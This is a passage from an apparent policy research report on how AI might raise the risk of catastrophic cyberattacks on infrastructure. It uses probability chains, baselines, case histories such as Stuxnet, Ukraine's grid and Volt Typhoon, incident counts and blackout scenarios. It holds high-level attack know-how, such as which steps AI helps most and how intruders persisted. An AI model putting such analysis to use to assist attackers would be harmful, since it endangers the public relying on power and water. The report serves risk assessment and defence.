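| Outage outlasting repair | 0.5 | 0.024 | 2 | 0 |

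AI can multiply a step's probability by at most 1 divided by that probability, since a probability cannot exceed 1. An AI that made every break-in succeed would raise the risk only from 0.012 to 0.020. If it also made every crossing into the control network succeed, the risk would reach 0.050, less than half of the 0.108 reached by tripling the probability of each of the two rarest steps. In this example, perfect hacking tools would therefore raise the risk less than moderate help with engineering and coordination.

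Murray and colleagues use the same reasoning to save their experts' time. They do not estimate AI's effect on any step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time, because AI could multiply that step's probability of success by at most 1.18.

These multipliers are upper limits, not predictions of what AI will do. Coordination has the most room for improvement, but AI may be bad at it, and only tests or real attacks can show whether it is. The number of actors or attempts has no such limit. To get the same ninefold increase from more attempts alone, attackers would have to make 45 a year instead of five, with the same chance of success each time.

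The ranking is different for defenders. Halving the probability of any one step halves the total risk. A defender with a limited budget should therefore start with the step whose probability is cheapest to halve, even if attackers already succeed at it fairly often.

Rodriguez and colleagues rank the steps of an attack by the resources each one takes. They call a step a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the total, and then measure how much AI reduces that amount. This method is useful because resources are often easier to estimate than the chance of success. But a step would not count as a bottleneck if it takes few resources to try and attackers nearly always fail at it, although AI might increase the risk most by helping with that step.

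When attackers have alternative routes, removing one step may leave some risk, so it is useful to measure how much the risk falls. In *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) modelled the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid with an attack graph, a map of the possible routes through a network with a probability for each move. They treated one device at a time as fully secure and recalculated the attack's expected impact. Securing the industrial control systems reduced the expected impact most.

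This ranking has two weaknesses. The real network's layout was not public, so Herttuainen and colleagues had to reconstruct it from their own assumptions. They also took standard scores for how easily attackers can exploit each software flaw, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and used them as probabilities, although these scores don't measure how often attacks succeed. The method can still help a defender decide which device to secure first, but its probabilities should not be used to forecast how often such attacks will happen.

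### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying average success rates can make a catastrophe look much less likely than it is. Suppose attackers succeed at each of five steps 50% of the time on average. If the steps are independent, about 3% of attempts get through all five. Now suppose half the attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and half are beginners who succeed 10% of the time. The average at each step is still 50%, but about 59% of the experts' attempts get through all five steps, and almost none of the beginners' do. Overall, about 30% of attempts succeed, nearly ten times the first estimate.

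The chain formula gives the right answer if the analyst uses conditional probabilities instead of 0.5 for every step. Half of all attackers pass the first step, but most of those who pass are experts, so the probability that they pass the second step is 0.82. For attackers who have passed every earlier step, the probability is 0.89 at the third step and close to 0.9 at each of the last two.

AI can cause the same problem, because one model may help with many steps. Jackson and colleagues expect AI capabilities to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at helping that code avoid detection. Suppose the next model in the invented example has a 50% chance of providing the help with process knowledge and the same chance of providing the help with coordination. The expected risk is 0.048 a year if the two are independent and 0.060 if they always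 come together. The chance of the worst case, in which the model provides both and the risk is 0.108 a year, rises from 25% to 50%.

Ignoring correlation can also make an estimate too high. Suppose a state makes one attempt every ten years because it fears retaliation, with a 2% chance of success, while a criminal gang makes nine attempts every ten years, each with a 0.1% chance. The average actor makes 0.5 attempts a year, and the average success rate is 1.05%. Multiplying these averages and doubling the result to cover both actors gives 0.0105 successful attacks a year, but calculating each actor's risk separately and adding the two gives 0.0029. States and gangs therefore need separate chains, especially if the actors most able to cause a catastrophe are also the most reluctant to try.

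Murray and colleagues build separate models for different kinds of attacker, and they make the probability of each step conditional on success at earlier steps. But they do not model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, even though they expect a higher chance of success to attract more attackers. According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Accounting for dependence quickly becomes laborious, because ten inputs form 45 pairs and an analyst would need some evidence about how each pair is related.

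### Alternative routes and repeated tries

A single chain also understates the risk if attackers have another way past one of the steps. Suppose there are two ways to cross into the control network, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. If either is enough and attackers can try both independently, the probability of crossing is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 0.58. This would raise the total risk in the invented example from 0.012 to 0.0174. If trying one way rules out the other, perhaps because a failure would expose the attackers, the probability of crossing is at most 0.4. Murray and colleagues use separate gates for these two cases. They acknowledge that leaving out routes nobody has thought of is a simplification. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models in effect give lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible scenarios.

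If each try at a step has a 10% chance of success, five independent tries give a 41% chance of at least one success. In practice, tries are seldom independent. A team that failed to coordinate an attack because it had too few engineers will probably fail again for the same reason, and a failed attempt at a regional blackout would put other operators on alert. Cheap AI labour should therefore help attackers most at steps where failure goes unnoticed and they can try something different next time, such as looking for a way into an office network.

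### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking almost any event into many steps can make it look improbable. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the reference website Arbital, illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because Trump would have to pass six stages with at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%.

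The article gives several reasons for such errors. People find it hard to imagine how much their view should change after a candidate wins four times against expectations. Some of the listed stages may be unnecessary. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that was supposed to be the last stage. People also tend to choose middling probabilities, and multiplying enough of these gives a tiny number. Someone who already doubts the outcome will be tempted to add more stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher quoted in the article, calls the whole method doomed.

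His conclusion seems too strong for infrastructure attacks. The multiplication rule is exact when each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded and every step is necessary. A single guess about a catastrophe that has never happened would rest on no better evidence, and it would be harder to criticise because the reasons would be hidden. But sceptics about these attacks should take his warning seriously, since they can always think of another obstacle. If one of them split process knowledge into four parts and gave each a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole step would fall from 0.2 to about 0.06 without any new evidence. They would notice this if they also estimated the whole step directly and asked why the two answers differed.

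Listing many obstacles to an outcome can make it look too unlikely. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which an analyst who wants an outcome to look likely lists many separate routes to it and overestimates each one a little. With 20 mutually exclusive routes, putting each at 2% instead of 0.5% raises the total from 10% to 40%. Long lists of ways AI could cause a disaster are open to this mistake.

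### Counting the same thing twice

The right number of steps is partly a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier for experts to think about and easier to match with a particular test of an AI model. But Murray and colleagues point out that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, so their combined estimates may not describe any coherent attack. They recommend splitting a step only until an expert can estimate it, and not splitting it at all if there are good data on how often the whole step succeeds.

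Analysts also leave out any step that could fail only for a reason an earlier step already covers. Suppose operators discover half of the intruders who try to cross into the control network. The 0.4 probability of crossing already accounts for those discoveries. If the analyst counts them again when estimating the probability of coordination, the calculated risk will be half what it should be.

Double counting can also exaggerate AI's effect. Suppose AI lets each group try twice as many ways into an operator's network. An analyst could treat this as twice as many attempts a year or as a higher probability of entry per attempt, but doing both would count the same extra tries twice. Double counting can also happen when an organisation adds up the results of several scenarios. If one scenario covers state attacks on the grid and another covers all attacks that use a stolen password, a state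 attack on the grid that uses a stolen password belongs to both, and the total will be too high unless the analyst removes the overlap.

### What to compare with

All these figures for AI's contribution depend on the chosen baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a six-part framework for making the comparison explicit. They designed it for open models, which anyone can download and run, but it works for other AI systems too. The invented example already contains most of its parts:

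1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The example has ten groups and a chain of five steps.
2. Estimate the existing risk without the AI in question, here 0.012 a year.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as the separation between networks and the speed of repair. The step probabilities already reflect them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that the AI adds to what was there before. In the example it is 0.096 a year.
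5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. Halving the last step through better repairs would bring the total down from 0.108 to 0.054.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how far the probabilities for process knowledge and coordination might be wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of different misuse risks and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but does not by itself establish that risk has increased. In their own preliminary assessment of automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk from open models to be low, partly because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with one. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers have. AI models have become far better at finding software flaws since that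 assessment in February 2024, so the risk needs to be reassessed.

The second step does not specify which world counts as the existing one. Three baselines are common. The first baseline is a world without AI, where attackers still have everything else they could get before, including ordinary software and engineers they can hire. The second is internet search only, which is convenient for experiments. One group of participants gets a search engine, and the other also gets the AI model. The third is a world where AI is already available, so attackers have the older models and the comparison measures what a new one adds.

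In the same invented example, suppose attackers with the newest model cause 0.108 catastrophes a year in each comparison. Attackers with only a search engine have no engineers to consult, so their probability of sufficient process knowledge is 0.1 instead of 0.2. Older AI models have already raised the probability of sufficient process knowledge to 0.5 and the probability of coordination to 0.25.

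| Baseline | Risk a year before the new model | Risk added by the new model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 0.006 | 0.102 | 18 |
| No AI | 0.012 | 0.096 | 9 |
| AI already available | 0.075 | 0.033 | 1.4 |

The same model multiplies the risk by 18 compared with no AI, or by 1.4 compared with the AI already available. The first comparison suits a government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed the threat. The second suits a company deciding whether to release one more model, provided that attackers can use the older ones. Kapoor and colleagues caution against assuming that attackers can't use a model just because its developer controls access to it, since the safeguards may fail.

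An experiment that compares people using a model with people using only internet search shows what the model adds for people like the participants. It may exaggerate the effect on a well-funded group, which could have hired an engineer, and it may miss the effect on coordination if the participants work alone. Keeping AI out of the search-only group is also getting harder, because search engines now often include AI-written answers.

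Data from real attacks have a related problem. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without advanced AI to become increasingly difficult to find, because attackers will use AI in ways that investigators cannot see. Estimates of AI's effect may then lack a reliable baseline, and experiments with recruited participants may be the only way to provide one. Such experiments can cover only some steps in an attack on infrastructure, since nobody can ethically test whether volunteers would black out a region.

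A baseline that moves with each release can also hide a large increase. If ten successive models each raised the risk by 25%, together they would multiply it by more than nine, although none would look alarming compared with its predecessor. Some AI companies' safety policies let them take marginal risk into account. To see the cumulative rise, these companies would need to compare each new model with a fixed baseline from an earlier year, not only with models already on the market.

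## The record of attacks without AI

To set a fixed baseline from an earlier year, analysts need to know what attackers could do before they had useful AI. The evidence consists of a few well-studied attacks, yearly counts of smaller ones, and a long Chinese campaign that has so far caused no damage. None of these was a catastrophe, so analysts cannot use the record to estimate how often catastrophes happen, but they can use it to learn where attackers succeeded and what stopped them.

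### Six attacks and their limits

Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never confirmed it. It attacked the plant at Natanz where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that break easily. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the program spread through ordinary computers, took over industrial controllers and used them to put physical stress on the centrifuges. The first known version surfaced in 2007, and Langner thinks it must have taken well over a year to develop. The plant's controls had no internet connection, and *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests that staff unknowingly carried the program inside.

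Stuxnet got past both the separation of networks and the system that protected the centrifuges, but the damage was modest. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, just over a tenth of the number installed at the peak. Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the replacements. The centrifuges broke so often in normal use that Iran had designed the plant for quick replacement, and according to Langner, Iran could make them faster than they crashed. Output of enriched uranium rose during those months, although it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce.

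Secrecy also made the attack expensive. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes Langner's estimate that well over half the development cost went into disguising the damage as ordinary unreliability. This required building a working copy of a group of centrifuges and running it with real uranium gas. Attackers who want the public to notice could save much of that money, and Langner concludes that a similar attack would not require the resources of a state. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the political scientist Lindsay, argues nearly the opposite, that turning access into a weapon is so complex that attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think.

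Russia's attacks on the Ukrainian grid fit Lindsay's view better. The attackers did not try to disguise the blackouts, so they avoided much of what made Stuxnet expensive, but they still could not keep the power off. In December 2015 Russian military intelligence cut power to about 225,000 customers. *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (Humphreys, 2024), a study for the US Congress, describes how the attackers got in through deceptive emails, obtained passwords for the control systems and opened circuit breakers remotely. They also erased files that the companies needed for recovery. They had probably been inside the networks for six months or more. Nearly every step succeeded, but the outage lasted only hours because crews could close the breakers by hand.

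The same organisation attacked again a year later, using software that issued the harmful commands itself. Experts consider this method more scalable because it does not need a person to operate each system. The attackers also tried to disable the relays that protect grid equipment from electrical faults. But their software had programming errors, and part of Kyiv lost power for only about an hour. Operators again closed breakers by hand, this time without a full view of the network, which put equipment at risk. In April 2022 the attackers tried an improved version against nine substations, and Ukrainian defenders quickly stopped it. Over six years, the attackers' methods became more ambitious, but the effects shrank. AI might have caught the programming errors, but crews could still have closed the breakers.

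The 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant was potentially the most dangerous of the six, because the intruders tampered with the safety instrumented system, which prevents explosions and toxic releases. They had reportedly been in the company's network since 2014. Their tampering triggered two emergency shutdowns, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. In 2022 the US Justice Department charged an employee of a Russian state research institute. Nobody outside the operation knows whether the attackers were ready to cause physical damage. As in Kyiv, they reached the right equipment but made a mistake with it. Assante and Lee would expect this of attackers who could not rehearse on an exact copy of the target.

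NotPetya and the Colonial Pipeline attack caused physical disruption without any such expertise. Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in June 2017 through an update to Ukrainian accounting software that it had been tampering with for at least two months. The program destroyed data on office computers around the world, and factories and ports that depended on those computers stopped. In 2021 a criminal gang locked Colonial Pipeline's office computers about a week after breaking in. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* reports that the company shut its pipeline for five days to contain the attack, affecting about 45% of the East Coast's fuel supply.

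| Attack | Attributed to | Preparation | Physical effect and duration | Cost | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, from 2007 | United States and Israel | Well over a year | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced over some months | $2–3 billion, by one vendor's estimate | Quick replacement; the attackers' wish to stay hidden |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Russian military intelligence | Six months or more | 225,000 customers without power for hours | No established figure | Manual operation |
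| Ukraine, 2016 | Russian military intelligence | Up to a year after the first attack | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour | No established figure | Programming errors; manual operation |
| Saudi plant, 2017 | Russian state research institute | Reportedly three years | Two emergency shutdowns | Not published | The attackers' mistakes; automatic shutdown |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | At least two months | Factories and ports stopped for days or weeks | About $10 billion | Control equipment mostly intact; companies rebuilt their computers |
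| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Criminal gang | About a week | Main East Coast fuel pipeline shut for five days | $4.5 million ransom; hundreds of millions to billions in wider losses | Pipeline undamaged; the company could restart it |

Attackers can therefore sometimes cause a physical disruption without crossing into the control network or understanding the machinery. An attack on a company's office computers is enough if the company cannot run its plant without them, or does not trust the controls while intruders are in its office network. AI already helps attackers most with the office side. Such a disruption usually ends sooner than one caused by broken equipment, because the machinery still works once the company restores its computers. To keep a whole region without power for weeks this way, attackers would have to disable many operators' computers at once, prevent the operators from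 running their plants by hand and stop them from rebuilding their systems.

### Volt Typhoon

Since at least 2021, a group that US officials call Volt Typhoon and attribute to the Chinese state has been breaking into American infrastructure companies without disrupting them. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with other American agencies and allied governments, reports that the group broke into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies have high confidence that the group is preparing to reach these organisations' operational technology and disrupt it in a crisis or war. China denies any involvement.

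The agencies infer this purpose from the group's behaviour. Spies normally take information and leave, or keep taking it. Volt Typhoon does little after obtaining working accounts, but it returns to the same organisations for years to make sure its access still works. Some of its targets would also be of limited value to a spy, because they are small organisations with weak security that provide essential services to larger ones or to important places.

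In early 2024, CISA reported that intruders had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years. That would date the first intrusions to 2019 or earlier. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), an entry in an academic database of cyberattacks, gives a later start of mid-2021. If CISA's report is right, some victims failed to notice the intruders for five years, and the 2% chance of discovery per site in the earlier illustration may be too high for small utilities, at least while intruders only wait.

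As far as anyone outside China knows, the group has made less progress towards the machinery. By 2024 the agencies had confirmed one case in which it moved into a control system and could have reached a second. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* describes later findings by Dragos, which sells OT security. Dragos says that during 2025 the group began interacting directly with devices connected to OT networks and stealing sensor and operational data. It also says a second group breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. A large attack would need this kind of specialised teamwork, and a state has organised it with human staff.

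US authorities have tried to shut the campaign down, without lasting success. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, reports on a three-year operation that may also have affected utilities and Energy Department facilities. Researchers at the telecommunications company Lumen exposed the operation in October 2026. One of them told McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, that the hackers routed each intrusion along a new path through up to six intermediate networks and devices.

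Volt Typhoon suggests that breaking into office networks is no longer a serious obstacle for a leading state, though AI could still help such a state maintain access to more sites with the same staff. The campaign is much weaker evidence about the later steps of an attack, because outside observers cannot tell whether an attacker has decided not to act or does not yet know how.

### Counting attacks with physical effects

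The most widely cited count comes from the incident database ICS STRIVE and Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells hardware for separating networks. Their *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. The report recommends the kind of hardware Waterfall sells, which is a reason to be careful with its conclusions, but it includes the full list of incidents, so others can check the count.

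To be included, an attack must be deliberate, have a physical consequence such as a production stoppage, and appear in public sources that the researchers trust. It must also affect manufacturing, transport, building automation, heavy industry or critical infrastructure. Attacks on hospitals, telephone networks and shops do not count. An attack that affects only office computers counts if it stops physical work. The 2025 list includes a container ship that ran aground because a state jammed its satellite navigation, though many people would not call that a cyberattack.

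Very few of the 57 attacks resemble those that analysts of catastrophic risk have in mind. Only seven affected oil and gas, water, electricity, or metals and mining. The most expensive of the 57 stopped Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for over a month and cost the UK economy an estimated 2.5 billion dollars. In earlier years, according to Ginter and colleagues, attackers compromised the OT itself in only about 30% of cases. In about another 30%, victims shut down as a precaution, and in a further 30% or so, they stopped because they depended on office systems that the attack had disabled. In the remaining 10%, the attack hit a supplier or customer.

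In *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, Peterson (2026), an independent specialist in operational technology (OT) security, thinks the number of such incidents has hardly changed since 2022 and is too small for percentages to mean much. Waterfall reported that attacks by states and hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) had doubled, from 7 to 14, but Peterson points out that state attacks fell from 6 to 3 while hacktivist attacks rose from 1 to 11. Ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, accounts for most of the overall fall, from 45 cases to 23.

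That leaves 20 attacks in 2025 by unknown or other attackers, compared with 24 the year before. Ginter and colleagues believe most of these were ransomware too, partly because hacktivists usually claim their attacks publicly. Since the unknown group also shrank, investigators' failure to identify attackers does not fully explain the fall in ransomware. Companies may also be disclosing fewer attacks. Ginter, in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, suggests that they fear lawsuits over inaccurate statements and so say as little as the law allows. He also attributes the fall to arrests and police action against the gangs' servers, and expects the numbers to rise again.

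The count misses attacks that victims kept secret, attacks in censored war zones, and reports in languages the team could not read. It also leaves out near misses, which may be more informative about catastrophic risk than another attack that locks a factory's computers. On 29 December 2025 Russian attackers damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites, and the attack also affected a plant that heats nearly half a million customers. The attackers had been in the networks for months. Electricity and heat kept flowing, so the attack is not among the 57. Poland's national cyber response team calculated that the grid would have kept working even if all the wind and solar sites had stopped at once.

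Other organisations count attempts, which gives far larger numbers. CSIS cites the security company Check Point's estimate that the average US energy or utility organisation faced more than 1,160 attempts a week in 2024. That figure depends on what Check Point's software counts as an attempt, and nearly all the attempts fail. Extrapolating from short trends has not worked well either. Reed (2023) reported Waterfall's warning that, if attacks kept growing at the same rate, they might shut down up to 15,000 industrial sites within five years. Peterson notes that Waterfall's latest report no longer gives a figure for sites. Three incidents had produced most of the previous year's increase.

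These counts are becoming less useful as a baseline for attacks without AI. Ginter notes that researchers began observing attacks automated with AI in 2025, and public reports have become so brief that his team can no longer tell how most attacks caused their effects. If investigators cannot tell whether an attacker reached the control network, they will rarely be able to tell whether AI helped.

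### Weaknesses and safeguards that were there before AI

Some operators connect control equipment directly to the internet, so an attacker can skip the office network. In 2025 hacktivists used these connections to open the floodgates of a Norwegian dam for several hours and to stop a small Polish hydroelectric plant. According to CSIS, Iran-linked hackers reached US utilities the same way in late 2023 and early 2024. These attacks were simple, which supports McConnell's view that many OT attacks need nothing new. An attacker without AI can exploit this weakness, and operators can remove it by disconnecting the equipment.

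Official figures for exposure are incomplete. In November 2024 the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency reported on an outside scan of 1,062 drinking water systems, which together serve about 193 million people. The scan found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, serving about 27 million. It did not test whether an intruder could get from those weaknesses to the pumps or the chemical dosing, so it does not show how many people's water an attacker could cut off. For electricity, CSIS cites an estimate by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, that about 60 new vulnerable points appear each day. A vulnerable point can be any device or program with a weakness, and many have no direct connection to the grid's controls.

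Several of the cases above involved weak separation between office and control networks. In Ukraine, the attackers needed only stolen passwords to operate the breakers remotely. Stuxnet reached control systems that were completely disconnected from other networks, but the attackers had to design it to spread on its own. It then infected computers far beyond Iran, which helped researchers discover it. Separation made the attack slower and harder to keep secret but did not prevent it.

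Many utilities lack the staff to notice an intruder who does cross. Rob Lee, head of Dragos, told The Record that several of the largest US electricity companies can find and remove Volt Typhoon, but that smaller utilities, such as those in the water sector, will probably never be able to. CSO Online's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks* (2026) gives Dragos's estimate that fewer than one in ten OT networks have the monitoring to detect such activity. Dragos sells this monitoring and its customers may not be typical, so the exact share is doubtful, but the long-lived footholds CISA found suggest that detection is often poor.

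Manual operation has the best record of any safeguard. Humphreys lists it among the reasons for Ukraine's resilience, along with operators' familiarity with Russian methods and foreign technical help. Manual operation depends on trained crews and on equipment that they can still run by hand, and automation can remove both. When an attack disabled a Russian system for certifying animal products in 2025, some meat plants switched to paper. According to Ginter and colleagues, others were so thoroughly automated that they had to stop for days.

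Spare parts matter as much if the attackers destroy control devices. Industrial sites often keep only a few spares for discontinued equipment. Ginter and colleagues warn that an attack that ruined most devices of one old model could force an emergency redesign lasting weeks or months. The Polish attackers damaged several kinds of device, so this risk is more than theoretical, although nobody has yet destroyed enough devices to noticeably affect a national grid.

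### How far states hold back

States with the most capable hackers have carried out few destructive attacks on infrastructure, which analysts usually attribute to fear of retaliation. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* makes the same argument and compares the situation to mutually assured destruction. In the same article, Paddy Harrington of the research company Forrester says that criminal gangs have their own reason to avoid hurting people, because it is bad for business. These opinions are reasonable, but little systematic research supports them, and governments do not publish the attacks they considered and rejected.

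Attackers' restraint has had limits in the known cases. Stuxnet damaged equipment in peacetime, and the Saudi intruders might have done the same if they had not made mistakes. In both cases the attackers hid their identity and targeted a single site. Attacks meant to be noticed have mostly come during armed conflict or in support of a military operation. Russia hacked the KA-SAT satellite network as it invaded Ukraine, and according to Ginter and colleagues, a US cyberattack in 2025 kept Iran from firing air-defence missiles at American bombers. The US operation against Venezuela's power supply also fits this pattern. The Polish attack fits it less well, since Poland is a NATO member and not at war with Russia.

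Lindsay argues that cyberattacks appeal most to states when deterrence is working, because they can do limited harm without provoking a war. This would explain why states carry out small, deniable attacks and avoid large ones. It would also mean that the risk of a large attack is low in most years and much higher in a few. Bamber and Shelley connect Volt Typhoon's preparations with a possible war over Taiwan. If such a war began, China might no longer hold back from attacking and could use all of its access at once. A yearly average from peaceful years would greatly understate the danger during such a war.

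Past attacks may also understate what states can do. Ginter and colleagues reason that a state will use the simplest method that achieves its aim, because defenders learn to block a sophisticated method once they have seen it. This is plausible but hard to refute, since any crude or unsuccessful attack could be a sign of hidden strength. The failures in Kyiv and Saudi Arabia are some evidence against it, because the attackers there used advanced methods.

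### Why there has been no catastrophe

Sceptics such as Halstead point out that no cyberattack has caused damage on a national scale. This limits how high the risk can have been, but the limit is not very low. In the invented example from the risk calculation, attackers without AI cause 0.012 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in the 16 years since researchers discovered Stuxnet is about 83%, compared with about 98% at a rate of 0.001 a year. The absence of catastrophes is therefore nearly as likely at the first rate as at one 12 times lower.

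The record also doesn't show why no catastrophic attack has happened. Attackers may lack the ability, those with the ability may lack the motive, or defenders may be good at preventing and repairing damage. Any of these would explain the clean record, but AI would affect the risk differently in each case. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, chosen so that the risk without AI is the same in all three cases. In this example, AI makes attackers up to ten times as likely to complete the steps of the attack itself and changes nothing else.

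| Explanation | Attempts a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Risk a year without AI | Risk a year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers lack ability | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Attackers lack motive | 1 every 500 years | 1 in 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 at most |
| Defenders prevent or repair the damage | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

If lack of ability is the obstacle, the risk rises tenfold. If lack of motive is the obstacle, the risk can at most double, because the few attackers who try already succeed half the time. If defence is the obstacle, the risk does not change, because attackers already complete their steps and operators still restore service. That last result would change if AI also helped attackers interfere with repairs, or if it helped defenders.

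Failed and partial attacks are better evidence for choosing between these explanations than the absence of catastrophic ones. The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a test of motive, because Russia had a capable cyber force, years of practice on the same grid and no evident wish to spare it. Its cyberattacks still caused only short, limited interruptions. Its missiles and drones damaged or destroyed 41 of 94 crucial high-voltage substations under government control, and Humphreys cites an estimate that the average household spent a total of five weeks without power between 10 October and the end of 2022. A lack of restraint was evidently not enough for Russia to cause a catastrophe by cyberattack. But Russia may have put less effort into hacking because it had missiles, and Ukraine's operators had more practice than most at running the grid manually.

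The reason no catastrophic attack has happened probably differs between attackers. China seems to have held back mainly by choice, although Volt Typhoon's access does not prove that it could cause a long blackout. Criminals have shown that they can stop a pipeline, but their aim is money. Technical mistakes and good defence both limited Russia's attacks in Ukraine. Lack of ability is the most likely obstacle for hacktivists and terrorists, so AI could make the most difference to them. In TechTarget, Katell Thielemann of the research company Gartner worries about this group because AI can explain a plant's control loops to any determined person who asks.

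If she is right, the effect should appear in smaller attacks well before a catastrophe. Hacktivists who now tamper with exposed equipment at small dams would begin to cause planned damage at better-defended sites. The rise from one hacktivist attack to 11 in 2025 is not yet a sign of this, since the best-known of those attacks needed little skill. Waterfall's figures would show the change only if victims began publishing the attackers' methods.

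## Scenario studies of a catastrophic attack on the power grid

No cyberattack has caused a catastrophe, so researchers have used hypothetical scenarios to study what one would require. They have mostly chosen the power grid, because water, hospitals, banks and telephones depend on it. The main public studies come from Lloyd's of London with the University of Cambridge, from the analyst Byron Tomes, and from GovAI. Their estimates of the blackout's size are roughly similar, but they give different explanations of how attackers could prolong it. Only the two later studies consider AI.

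### How a grid fails and recovers

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Operators track the balance through the frequency of the current, which in North America should stay close to 60 cycles a second. If a large station stops, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. Other stations then increase their output, but if they have too little in reserve, automatic equipment cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

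Protective relays disconnect any line or generator whose readings leave the safe range. Each disconnection puts more strain on the equipment still running, which may trigger more relays, and a local failure can spread across a region within minutes in a cascading blackout. The relays also keep most of the machinery intact, which makes a quick recovery possible. According to *Electric grid cyberattack* (Tomes, 2024), operators can usually recover from a cascade within 24 hours, while manufacturers need months to replace a wrecked generator or large transformer.

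To restart a grid after a total blackout, engineers begin with the few power stations that can start without outside electricity. They supply a small area from each one, add customers as more stations come back, and then join the areas together. Operators can also split a failing grid into areas that each balance their own supply and demand, to stop blackouts from cascading between them. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton, 2026) proposes this "power islanding" as a defence.

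Data centres have recently made it harder to balance supply and demand on the grid. *Nine Days From The Dark* (Walter, 2026), an essay on grid failures, describes a routine fault after which backup systems at data centres took 1,800 megawatts of demand off the US grid at once. NERC, the grid's standards body, issued its highest-level alert in May 2026 after a run of such incidents. Its chief engineer still considers a cascading collapse of the whole national grid unlikely.

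### Three studies of much the same blackout

A study by Lloyd's and Cambridge (Lloyd's, 2015) examined what an attack on the grid would cost insurers. In its scenario, attackers damage 50 of the nearly 700 generators supplying the north-eastern United States, starting a cascade that leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC without power. Specialists designed the attack and others reviewed it, and the study's advisers included people from NERC, the Department of Homeland Security and the security company Dragos. For security reasons, the study describes the method only superficially, so outsiders cannot check whether it would work. According to Fortune (2015), the damage is $243 billion in the mildest variant and $1 trillion in the worst, in which the attackers disable twice as many generators.

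The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies' *Lloyd's Business Blackout* (2015) calls the attack improbable but technically possible. It also mentions a benchmark of 1 in 200. Insurers commonly use a 1-in-200-year loss to test whether they could survive a very bad year, so the figure is better evidence of what Lloyd's wanted insurers to prepare for than of how often such attacks will happen. Fortune reads it as an estimate of the attack's likelihood, which would mean about a 5% chance in a decade if the probability is yearly.

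Tomes spent two weeks working out how the Lloyd's scenario could happen and how AI might contribute. He took its damage estimate as a plausible starting point, though possibly too high, and compared the scenario with past attacks and accidents. He was more doubtful about the physical effects. The attackers in the Lloyd's study remove about a tenth of generating capacity, and Tomes thinks this would bring down the whole grid only if demand were high and reserves low. Even then, operators might replace the lost output within a day. Experts also disagree about whether a cyberattack can destroy a generator. US government researchers destroyed one in a 2007 test, but they had switched off its protective equipment.

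Tomes concluded that a catastrophic attack on the power grid was highly improbable, mainly because attackers would have to compromise so many control systems, but that AI would gradually make one more feasible. His evidence about AI is now outdated. One of the models he discussed, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 2.5% of professional-level hacking challenges.

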